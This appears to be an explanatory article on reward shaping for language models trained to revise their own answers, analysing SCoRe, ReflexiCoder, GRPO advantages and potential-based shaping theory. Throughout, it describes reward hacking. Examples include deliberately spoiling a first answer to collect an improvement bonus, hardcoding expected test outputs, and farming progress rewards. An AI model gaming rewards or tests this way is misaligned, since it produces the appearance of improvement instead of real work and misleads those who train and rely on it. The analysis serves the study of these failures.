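# Rewarding improvement when language models revise their own answers: how bonus and stagnation terms can be gamed

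## How is a language model trained to revise its own answers?

In self-refinement, a language model answers a question, then reviews and revises its answer one or more times. Any chat model will attempt this if a user asks it to check its work. Researchers also train models for it with reinforcement learning: the model works through problems whose answers a computer can score, and training makes the high-scoring runs more likely. The reward often depends on more than the last answer. An improvement bonus adds reward when a revision scores higher than the answer before it. A decline penalty subtracts reward when the revision scores lower, and a stagnation penalty subtracts it when the score stays the same and is below the maximum. Designers add these terms to encourage models to revise, but some of the incentives they create may work against good answers.

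### What training reinforces

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), draws a token from those probabilities, and repeats. A trajectory is one complete run, including the question, the first answer and every revision. Each answer has a quality score, with r0 for the first answer, r1 for the first revision and so on up to rn. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) number the scores this way in *ReflexiCoder* for a model that writes a program, looks for bugs in it and rewrites it. Their score is the share of tests that the program passes.

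The scores come from a verifier. For mathematics this may be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it may be a set of tests. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) counts verifiers as reward models in a broad sense and says their scores can come from human ratings, fixed rules, tools such as compilers, or other language models acting as judges. Many verifiers return only 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

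Policy-gradient training turns scores into changes in the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds the whole family of methods on one expression, which in the form most common today reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and πθ(a | s) is the probability of writing token a after text s. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than average. The update makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

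Suppose every trajectory in a batch earns between 5 and 6 points. If training used these rewards directly, it would make every trajectory more likely, and the model would learn only from the small differences in how strongly each one was reinforced. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, here an average reward, from each trajectory's reward. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled tokens, subtracting it removes much of the noise without changing the expected update. Training then reinforces whatever made a trajectory score higher than the model's other attempts, so a bonus that puts a trajectory ahead affects the update just as correctness would.

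### Revision with and without feedback

In some set-ups the model receives outside information between its answers, such as an error message, a failed test or a comment from a person. Even a bare request to try again can carry information. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the dialogue ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so a further prompt always means that the last answer was wrong, and the model never has a chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The reward is +1 for a correct answer on any attempt and −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format.

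Revision without feedback, called intrinsic self-correction, is harder. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use an answer checker during training and assume that none is available afterwards. When they prompt the model for a second attempt, they tell it that there might be an error, whether or not there is one. The checker's scores affect the model's parameters but never appear in its input. After training, the model therefore has to estimate whether its first answer is right before keeping or changing it.

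Models that haven't been trained to revise their answers often do it badly. When Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. Revision turned a wrong answer into a right one on 4.6 percent of all problems (the wrong-to-right rate) and a right answer into a wrong one on 15.8 percent (the right-to-wrong rate). Earlier research cited in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) attributes the difficulty mainly to finding the mistake, since models can repair an error when someone points out where it is.

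More recent models do better, though how much better depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to revise without feedback and found that revision raised the score, pooled across models, on every benchmark. The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these puzzles are easy to check, and revision never turned more than 2.1 percent of answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, that share reached as high as 13.25 percent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems. The model corrected 12.75 percent of its answers on the same set, so its score fell by half a point. A reward for changing answers therefore acts on a model that often cannot tell whether a change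 will help.

### The group-relative advantage

Training needs an estimate of the average against which to compare each run. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, samples several trajectories for the same question and compares them with one another. For a group of G trajectories with rewards R1 to RG, the advantage of trajectory i is

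Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, with μ = (1/G) Σ Rⱼ and σ = √[(1/G) Σ (Rⱼ − μ)²]

so μ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation. R is the reward for the whole trajectory, with any bonuses and penalties included, while r0 to rn are the scores of the single answers.

If three of four trajectories fail and one succeeds, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful trajectory an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four succeed and one earns an extra 0.01 from a minor term in the reward, that trajectory also gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

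| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1.01 | 1.0025 | 0.00433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1.01 | 0.7525 | 0.434 | −1.73, +0.57, +0.57, +0.59 |

In the last group, one run fails, so the extra 0.01 of reward puts the best run's advantage only 0.02 above that of the other two successes. The extra reward has its full effect, an advantage of 1.73, only when the other rewards in the group are all equal. This is also the largest advantage possible with four trajectories. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives a general upper bound of √(G − 1) for a group of G trajectories, however large the gap in reward.

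Software usually adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 lowers the advantage in the second group only from 1.73 to 1.69, so it has much effect only on reward differences of about its own size. When all rewards in a group are equal, the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the model learns nothing from that group.

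Unanimous groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong, are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, 44 percent of groups would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. This figure is for single answers and will differ for runs with revisions, but it shows that a small extra term could affect many groups. If a bonus or penalty varies within a unanimous group, the group starts to produce updates, and their direction depends only on that term.

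It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied film recommendations in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, where the reward for a film was the share of people answering a request who had named it. In a group where only one list scores a hit, a film named by one person in 40 earns the same advantage as a film named by all 40. One of their training runs with this reward collapsed, with the model drifting far from its starting point after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once they controlled the length of its lists, and they describe this amplification of small rewards as a worst case. They find that dividing by the standard deviation is nearly harmless when rewards are 0 or 1, because in groups of eight the standard deviation varies by a factor of at most 1.51, excluding groups where every answer gets the same reward.

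A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a reward difference of a hundredth of a point stays small. This also weakens the training signal from hard questions that only one or two samples in the group get right.

### Which answer gets the credit

A trajectory with revisions contains several answers, so training needs a way to determine which parts of it each reward should reinforce, a problem called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, notes that the simplest policy-gradient methods, GRPO and the older REINFORCE, give every token in a trajectory the same advantage, which is crude but works for shorter trajectories.

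Suppose there are four trajectories with two answers each, one for every combination of right and wrong. Under whole-run credit, the final score r1 is the reward for the entire trajectory. Under separate credit, each answer's own score is compared only with the scores of answers in the same position. Either way, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is +1 or −1.

| Trajectory | r0 | r1 | Whole-run credit: first answer, revision | Separate credit: first answer, revision |
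|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, then right | 0 | 1 | +1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| right, then right | 1 | 1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| right, then wrong | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | +1, −1 |

With whole-run credit, training reinforces the wrong first answer in the top row as strongly as the revision that repaired it. In the bottom row, it discourages a correct first answer because of a later mistake. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the top-row problem "misguided reinforcement". *MTDrive* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a model that plans a car's path, receives collision warnings from a simulator and plans again. A poor first plan earns reward whenever the run as a whole does well. *MTDrive* switches to separate credit, applying each plan's score to that plan's own tokens.

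However, whole-run credit does not by itself teach a model to make mistakes. The two wrong first answers in the table receive +1 and −1, which cancel, and so do the two right ones. Over many samples, the misplaced credit is mostly noise, as long as runs that begin badly do not receive a higher total reward on average. If they do, whole-run credit directly reinforces the tokens of those bad first answers.

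Crediting each answer separately blocks that route, but a first answer that contains a useful half of the solution then gets no credit for making a good revision possible. *REVES* (2026) raises the related objection that scoring each response on its own treats all wrong answers the same, although near misses are the most worth learning from.

Many methods fall between these two. *PAG* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which joins all the answers into one sequence and places a reward at the end of each answer. In the standard calculation, a token's return is the sum of all rewards that come after it, so the first answer's tokens are also credited with any bonus placed on the revision. To prevent this, the designer has to stop the sum at the end of each answer. Jiang and colleagues instead compute one advantage per trajectory, from a total that combines final success, changes in score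 and the number of revisions, and apply it in full to every token.

### Shaping, hacking and over-optimisation

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to guide learning towards the behaviour the designer wants. Kumar and colleagues, for example, reward progress between answers because their models otherwise tended to give their best answer first and then change little. Potential-based shaping, one family of these methods, adds only the change in a function's value from one state to the next and, under standard assumptions, preserves the original objective.

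Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs passes every test without solving the problem. Even when the verifier scores every answer correctly, a model could exploit the way the reward combines those scores.

Over-optimisation means raising a score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. At first a higher score mostly reflects better answers, but later a growing share of the gain can come from the verifier's errors.

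Bonus and stagnation terms might go wrong in three ways. A model could learn to spoil its first answer, because a lower start leaves more improvement to reward. It could replace a good answer with a worse one, because another revision offers a chance of earning a bonus or escaping the stagnation penalty. Or it could stop refining too early, because each further attempt risks a penalty that stopping avoids. Jiang and colleagues chose these terms to guard against the last two problems. They wanted to keep a policy from "sacrificing existing high-quality answers" and from halting before it reached the best score.

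## How are the bonus and stagnation terms built, and why were they added?

A model rewarded only for correct answers may learn to answer well the first time without learning to correct itself. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this problem with an improvement bonus that becomes a penalty when a revision makes the answer worse. In 2026, the reward for ReflexiCoder added a stagnation penalty and several other terms.

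### Behaviour collapse

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. To make the examples, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and then revise its answers. An existing method called STaR keeps only the runs in which the model corrected a wrong answer. Another method, Pair-SFT, creates artificial corrections by pairing wrong answers with right ones.

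After STaR training, revision still lowered accuracy, from 55.4 percent on the first answer to 41.2 percent on the second. The training examples showed only wrong answers being corrected, so the model had never seen a right answer left unchanged. Adding examples in which both answers were right cut the right-to-wrong rate from 19.6 to 2.2 percent, but the wrong-to-right rate also fell, from 5.4 to 2.6 percent. Pair-SFT gained 1.8 points from revision without such examples. With them, its accuracy was 55.0 percent on both answers, and revision neither corrected any wrong answers nor made any right answers wrong.

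In behaviour collapse, the model gives its best first answer and then changes little or nothing. Kumar and colleagues measured how much of the text changed between answers and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits, while the original model sometimes rewrote large parts.

Supervised training also created a mismatch between the model's own mistakes and those in its training examples. The Pair-SFT model became better at repairing a fixed set of first answers written by the original model, but worse at repairing its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the current model generates every run it learns from.

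However, reinforcement learning did not prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model only for its second answer, expecting the gap between the two answers to widen. Both answers improved, but the gap did not grow, and the model soon changed its answer much less often.

Their explanation is that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can learn to improve its first answer, or to get the first answer right and repeat it. A large model can do the second on problems it sees repeatedly, but only the first helps with new problems that it initially gets wrong. The collapse also gets worse over time, because once the model rarely changes its answer, few of its runs contain a repair for training to reinforce.

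### Two training stages and a bonus

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer and keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written by penalizing KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This penalty has a weight of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty that keeps the whole model from drifting. Because the first answer can barely change, the model can increase its reward only by revising better.

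The second stage trains both answers and rewards each for being correct. It also adds a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

bonus = α · (r1 − r0), with α = 10

Every score is 0 or 1, so there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Revision | Bonus | Total reward for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +10 | 11 |
| right | right | 0 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | −10 | −10 |

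There is no stagnation penalty here, since a wrong answer that stays wrong earns 0.

The total reward for the revision, r1 + 10(r1 − r0), equals 11r1 − 10r0. Because r0 is fixed before the model starts its revision, the term −10r0 acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update to the revision. The remaining term, 11r1, makes a correct revision count eleven times as much as a correct first answer. The baseline also concentrates learning on the runs where revision changed whether the answer was correct. The reward is close to zero when a right answer stays right or a wrong one stays wrong, about +10 when the revision corrects a wrong answer, and about −10 when it spoils a right one.

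This arithmetic depends on how SCoRe assigns credit. Its discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count towards earlier text, is zero, so the first answer gets credit only for its own correctness. Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with α = 1, and the model collapsed as it had under ordinary training. Both settings differ from the standard recipe, so it is hard to tell whether the weaker bonus or the shared credit caused the collapse.

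### What the bonus added

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and tested it on 500 MATH problems. For code, they trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested it on HumanEval, another such set. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| Test and model | First answer | Revision | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
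| MATH, original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Training changed the effect of revision on MATH accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, though, and the share it corrected rose from about 10 to 14.5 percent.

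On HumanEval, the gain came mainly from repairs, which nearly doubled. The first answer was slightly less accurate than before training, by two of the 164 problems.

To find out what each part of SCoRe contributed, Kumar and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and trained again on MATH.

| Version | First answer | Revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
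| Without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| Trained on single answers only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |

The bonus adds a modest 1.8 points to final accuracy, or nine problems out of 500. Using the bonus without the first stage worked less well than using the first stage without the bonus. The case for the bonus rests more on the explanation of why models collapse than on this difference.

SCoRe trained models for only one revision. When Kumar and colleagues had the trained model keep revising until it had given ten answers, accuracy rose slightly after the second answer and then levelled off.

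### ReflexiCoder: several revisions and a graded score

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang et al., *Findings of the ACL*, July 2026) rewards changes in quality over a longer series of revisions. It scores a program by the share of tests passed, so a revision can raise the score without making the program fully correct. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 16,800 programming problems.

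The model writes the whole run as one text and never sees a test result. It reasons about the problem, writes a program, and then writes a reflection that begins with one of two labels. One label means it has found a bug, so it rewrites the program and reflects again. The other means it considers the program correct and sees room only to make it faster or tidier, so it makes one such revision and stops. A correct first program therefore still gets revised. The instructions allow at most five programs, including the first, so the model can make up to four revisions.

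In one published example, the first program was supposed to check that a sequence was strictly increasing, but it also accepted equal neighbours. The model's first revision fixed this by changing one comparison sign. The second precomputed some powers of two to save time. If the repaired program already passes every test, the second revision cannot raise the score, so a reward that penalised every lack of improvement would penalise that revision.

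The **format gate**, F, is 1 if the run has all its parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. When F is 0, the whole run gets zero reward, however good the code is. The scoring program relies on the format to find each answer.

**The cycle penalty.** P(n) multiplies most of the reward by a number that depends on n, the number of revisions. It is 1 for up to five revisions. Beyond that, with k = n − 5,

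P(n) = 1/(1 + 0.1k²) · e^(−0.05k) · [1 − 0.1 sin(πk/2)]

This gives 0.78 for six revisions, 0.65 for seven, 0.50 for eight and 0.31 for nine. Jiang and colleagues included the sine because models can get stuck repeating the same wrong program or switching between two wrong ones, and they hoped an uneven penalty would help models break out of these loops. At the published setting, the sine only makes the steps uneven, so each additional revision still lowers P(n).

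It isn't clear that the penalty should ever apply. A run with four or fewer revisions always has P(n) = 1, and the format rules forbid more than four. Yet Jiang and colleagues' training curves show P(n) rising during training and levelling off at different heights for models of different sizes. Many runs may have exceeded the limit, or the curves may show something other than the published formula. Jiang and colleagues have made their code public, but the calculations below use the published formula.

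Each revision t receives an improvement signal m_t that depends on how the score changed. For gains and losses, the formula divides the change by s = 0.1 and then applies tanh, a function that rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1.

| What happens to the score | Signal | Value at the published settings |
|---|---|---|
| It rises by d | tanh(d/s) | 0.76 for a gain of 0.1, 0.96 for 0.2, over 0.99 from 0.3 |
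| It stays at the maximum | +h_pos | +0.05 |
| It falls by d | −tanh(d/s) | −0.76 for a loss of 0.1, −0.96 for 0.2, below −0.99 from 0.3 |
| It stays the same, below the maximum | −h_neg | −1.0 |

The four terms are an improvement bonus, a small reward for leaving a perfect program perfect, a decline penalty and a stagnation penalty. The stagnation penalty equals the maximum decline penalty.

Jiang and colleagues give three aims for this design: to reward every gain in proportion to its size, to penalise both decline and stagnation while improvement is possible, and to avoid penalising a model for leaving a perfect answer unchanged. This should keep the model from stopping early or giving up good answers for temporary gains. The design meets the first aim only for small changes. A revision that fixes 30 percent of the tests earns almost the same signal as one that fixes all of them.

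**The time weights.** A run with several revisions has several signals, and the formula takes their weighted average, with later revisions counting more:

w_t = e^(λt) / Σ e^(λk), with λ = 0.2 and the sum running over all n revisions

With two revisions the weights are 0.45 and 0.55, and with four they rise from 0.18 to 0.33. The weights always add up to 1, so the average stays between −1 and 1, and a model can't accumulate bonuses just by splitting one repair into many small ones.

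The average then joins a reward for final success in a term for trajectory quality:

Q = [rₙ = 1] + η · Σ w_t m_t, with η = 0.5

The bracket is 1 if the last program passes every test and 0 if it does not.

**The efficiency term.** Jiang and colleagues worried that a model trained only on Q and the cycle penalty might settle on a fixed number of revisions and ignore how hard the problem was. They added a reward for improving in few steps:

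E(n) = [rₙ = 1]/n + (rₙ − r0)/max(1, n − 1)

The tiny constant in the second denominator makes no practical difference. The first part gives a full point for a correct final program after one revision, half a point after two and a third after three. The second part is another improvement bonus, measured from the first program to the last. Jiang and colleagues describe it as the average gain per revision, but the divisor is the same for one revision as for two. Despite the worry about a fixed number of revisions, the trained model revised exactly once on all but one of the 1,304 problems in HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a larger set of programming tasks.

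**The total.** The complete reward combines the parts with weights of 0.5 for quality, 1.0 for efficiency and 1.0 for format:

R = F · P(n) · [0.5 · Q + 1.0 · E(n)] + 1.0 · F

### Two runs worked through

Suppose the first program and its only revision both pass every test, giving scores of (1, 1). The score stays at the maximum, so the signal is 0.05, and with only one revision the signal's weight is 1. Quality is 1 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 1.025, which contributes 0.5125 after weighting. Efficiency is 1/1 + 0 = 1. The format adds another 1, for a total of 2.5125, or 2.51 rounded.

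Now suppose the scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. The first revision improves the program and gets a signal of 0.995, but the second leaves the score at 0.7 and gets −1. The later revision has more weight, so the average is −0.10 even though the program improved overall.

| Part of the reward | Scores (1, 1) | Scores (0.4, 0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Final program correct (in Q) | 0.50 | 0 |
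| Improvement signal (in Q) | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Final program correct (in E) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gain from first to last program (in E) | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | 2.51 | 1.27 |

The improvement signal is a small part of the total reward. It is multiplied by 0.5 twice, so it can add or subtract at most 0.25. Final correctness adds 0.5 through the quality term, and the efficiency term can add as much as 2. Under GRPO, a small term can still determine the update when the rest of the reward is equal across a group, but in mixed groups the efficiency term has far more influence.

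The formula from Jiang and colleagues gives a run with scores of 0 and 1 a reward of 3.75, which is more than it gives a run whose first program is already correct and needs only a brief revision. They write, however, that the second kind of run gets the highest reward.

### Results and ablation

Jiang and colleagues tested the trained model with and without the instructions to reflect. Without them, the model wrote a single program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. LiveCodeBench and CodeForces contain harder, competition-style problems.

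| Benchmark | Single program | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 94.51 | 95.73 |
| BigCodeBench | 35.00 | 36.84 |
| LiveCodeBench | 52.21 | 54.12 |
| CodeForces | 37.34 | 37.68 |

These are strong results for a model of this size. With revision, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a much larger model from 2025, on stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. It scored 87.80 percent to GPT-5.1's 87.20 percent on the stricter HumanEval, and both scored 79.10 percent on the stricter MBPP.

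Most of the improvement over Qwen3-8B, however, appears without any revision. On LiveCodeBench, training raised the single-program score by 14.46 points, from 37.75 percent, and allowing revision added another 1.91. On CodeForces, training added 13.64 points and revision added 0.34. Jiang and colleagues see this as a success of the reward, which they say trains the model to write a good program on the first try. It also resembles the outcome Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent, in which nearly all the improvement is in the first answer.

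Comparing the two modes doesn't isolate the effect of revising, though, because the instructions also change how the model writes. On BigCodeBench, it used an average of 2,422 tokens with revision and 3,477 without. The longest outputs in both modes stop at about 16,384 tokens, which suggests a length limit that may have cut off some programs in the mode without revision. A cleaner test would compare the first and last programs within the same runs.

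Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one part of the reward removed. On LiveCodeBench, the score fell from 52.21 percent to 42.41 percent without the efficiency term, and to 39.19 percent without the improvement signal. The 52.21 percent is the full model's single-program score, so this comparison seems to measure how well the models write a program without revising it. If so, it supports the claim that the terms improve first programs but is weak evidence about whether they improve revision.

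Removing the improvement signal also causes a surprisingly large fall, leaving the model only 1.4 points above the untrained Qwen3-8B. In a separate comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained a model with a plain pass-or-fail reward and none of the added terms, and the full version beat it by just 5.22 points on average over three harder benchmarks. Removing one term therefore seems to have done more damage than removing all of them. The remaining terms may work badly without the improvement signal, or results may vary a good deal between training runs. The gap on LiveCodeBench could also be larger than the average.

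A similar doubt applies to the cycle penalty. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the ablation that every part they removed is indispensable, including the cycle penalty, but this penalty should have had no effect on runs that kept to the limit.

No version removes only the stagnation penalty. The version without the improvement signal drops all four cases at once, so its lower score could reflect the loss of the bonus, of either penalty or of the small reward for keeping a perfect program. Jiang and colleagues also varied the weights on format, quality and efficiency, and found that results held up over a wide range but got worse when the weight on quality was too high. That weight applies to both final correctness and the improvement signal, so this test can't separate their effects either.

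As further evidence for the terms, they fit surfaces that relate the quality of the final program to P(n) and Q during training. Quality is highest where both are high. But Q includes a full point for a correct final program, so it would rise with final quality even if the improvement signal had no effect.

In the training curves, average Q became positive and stayed there for models with four billion parameters or more. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion, it declined after early training and remained negative. A run that ends with a correct program has a Q of at least 0.5, and no run can fall below −0.5, so a negative average means that most of the small model's runs ended with a failing program. This model also reached the highest format score of any size, which shows that it had learned to produce the required sequence of program, reflection and revision, but not to write revisions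 that worked.

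## When does an added reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A reward for progress can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Randløv and Alstrøm found this in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

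A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and gave a form that avoids them. Their result shows which improvement bonuses are safe for self-refinement and where published bonuses depart from the safe form.

### The theorem and its proof

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step between them and earns 100 for the step into the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it moves forward and back. With no time limit, it can earn more this way than by reaching the goal.

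The fix is to give each position a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns an extra 3 points, but a step back loses 3. Moving forward and back then loses 2 points overall, as in the original task.

In general, the potential Φ(s) can be any function of the state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping adds

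F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that every best policy for the task with F is also a best policy for the task without it, and vice versa.

The proof is short for runs that end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaped rewards of a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, ... and ends in s_N. If U is the run's original discounted reward, the total with shaping is

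U + Σ γⁱ[γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

with the sum running from i = 0 to N − 1. The run gains each intermediate potential when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves, so these terms cancel. Such a sum is called telescoping. Only the two ends remain. No action affects Φ(s₀), because the run starts there whatever the agent does. If Φ(s_N) is zero, shaping therefore shifts the total of every run from the same start by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. This covers mediocre policies as well as the best ones.

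Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other form of added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every task, though other forms can do so in a particular task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse depends on an assumption about the transitions between states, and that later work derived a similar result from a weaker assumption.

Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, designed an added reward for agents that follow instructions in a grid world. The agent earns a small bonus for finishing a relevant subtask, at most once per subtask in each run. If it completes the whole task, the bonuses are subtracted from its reward at the last step. It keeps them when it fails, since otherwise it would learn nothing from partial progress. The bonuses are small enough that all of them together are worth less than completing the task, so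 a failed run can't earn more than a successful one.

### Where a run ends, and potentials that change

The condition on the last state is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, worth 0 and 100 points. If the potential is 1,000 at the 0-point ending and 10 at the 100-point ending, the last step gives a reward of 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent prefers the 0-point ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes the problem. In Klassen's example the goal can keep a potential of 9, because every run ends there.

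When training cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps, the state it has reached counts as its ending, so the potential there must also be zero. A self-refinement run ends after its last revision, so keeping the last answer's score as the potential there affects the total reward.

When the potential is zero at the end, the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) account for this in simulated robot tasks by capping the potential at 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, so the final step still earns at least 0.1. They learn the potential from a model that compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. Inaccurate comparisons don't change which policies are best, although a poor potential helps learning less.

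Their potential also changes during training, as the image comparisons accumulate. They rely on Devlin and Kudenko (2012), which extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The cancellation still works if the run loses the same value on leaving a state that it gained on entering it. Updating the potential between runs doesn't affect this, but updating it during a run would leave a remainder unless the formula subtracted the value gained on entry.

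### Counting improvement from the first answer

To apply the theorem to self-refinement, treat each whole answer as one step and use its score as the potential. Suppose an improvement bonus and a decline penalty pay and charge at the same rate α, without discounting. Over a whole run they add up to

α[(r1 − r0) + (r2 − r1) + ... + (rn − rn₋₁)] = α(rn − r0)

The scores in between cancel, so the model gains nothing by making a revision worse and then repairing it. But the first answer's score, r0, remains, and it varies because the model writes that answer itself. The bicycle's starting position, in contrast, doesn't depend on what the rider does. A bonus that starts counting after the first answer therefore subtracts α from the total reward when that answer is perfect and nothing when it is worthless.

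Counting gains from the question itself removes the penalty on the first answer's score. There is nothing to score before the first answer, so the potential is 0 and the first answer's gain is r0. This gain cancels the −r0 in the sum and leaves αrn. The table compares the two versions when the basic reward is the final score and α is 1.

| Scores (r0, r1) | Final score alone | With bonus counted from the first answer | With bonus counted from the question |
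|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the bonus measures improvement from the first answer, a run that starts wrong and ends right earns twice as much as a run that is right throughout. If it measures improvement from the question, before any answer is given, both runs earn 2. The final potential is not zero in this second version, but the leftover term rn equals the basic reward, so adding it doubles the reward without changing which behaviour earns the most.

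This holds only if the bonus and the basic reward use the same score. Suppose the basic reward gives 1 point for a program that passes every test, while the bonus uses the share of tests passed. A cautious program always passes 80 percent of the tests. A bolder one passes all of them half the time and none otherwise. Under the basic reward alone, the bolder program earns 0.5 on average and the cautious one earns 0. With a bonus of weight α counted from the question, the cautious program earns 0.8α and the bolder one averages 0.5 + 0.5α, so the cautious program earns more once α exceeds about 1.67.

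A bicycle can return to an earlier position, but a model that keeps writing never returns to an earlier state, because its text only grows. Any added reward can therefore be written as a potential difference, with Φ defined as the bonus collected so far. This form alone doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. That depends on the value of Φ at the end of the run. For undiscounted rewards, we can test this by adding up the extra reward over each complete run. If every run on the same question gets the same total, the best behaviour cannot change.

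A bonus that passes this test has no effect under GRPO with whole-run credit, because it adds the same amount to every trajectory in the group and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning only if training assigns different credit to different parts of a run.

Such a bonus also would not break the tie behind behaviour collapse, in which learning to correct a wrong first answer earns the same reward as learning to get the first answer right. A designer who wants the reward itself to favour correction has to give up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged.

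### Capped gains, growing weights and a fixed charge

ReflexiCoder's reward has two terms that depend on improvement, an efficiency term and an improvement signal. A run with scores of 0 and 1 receives 1.24 points more than a run whose first program is already perfect, with scores of 1 and 1. The efficiency term accounts for 1.00 of this difference because, in a run with one revision, it equals the full gain r1 − r0. The improvement signal accounts for the other 0.24.

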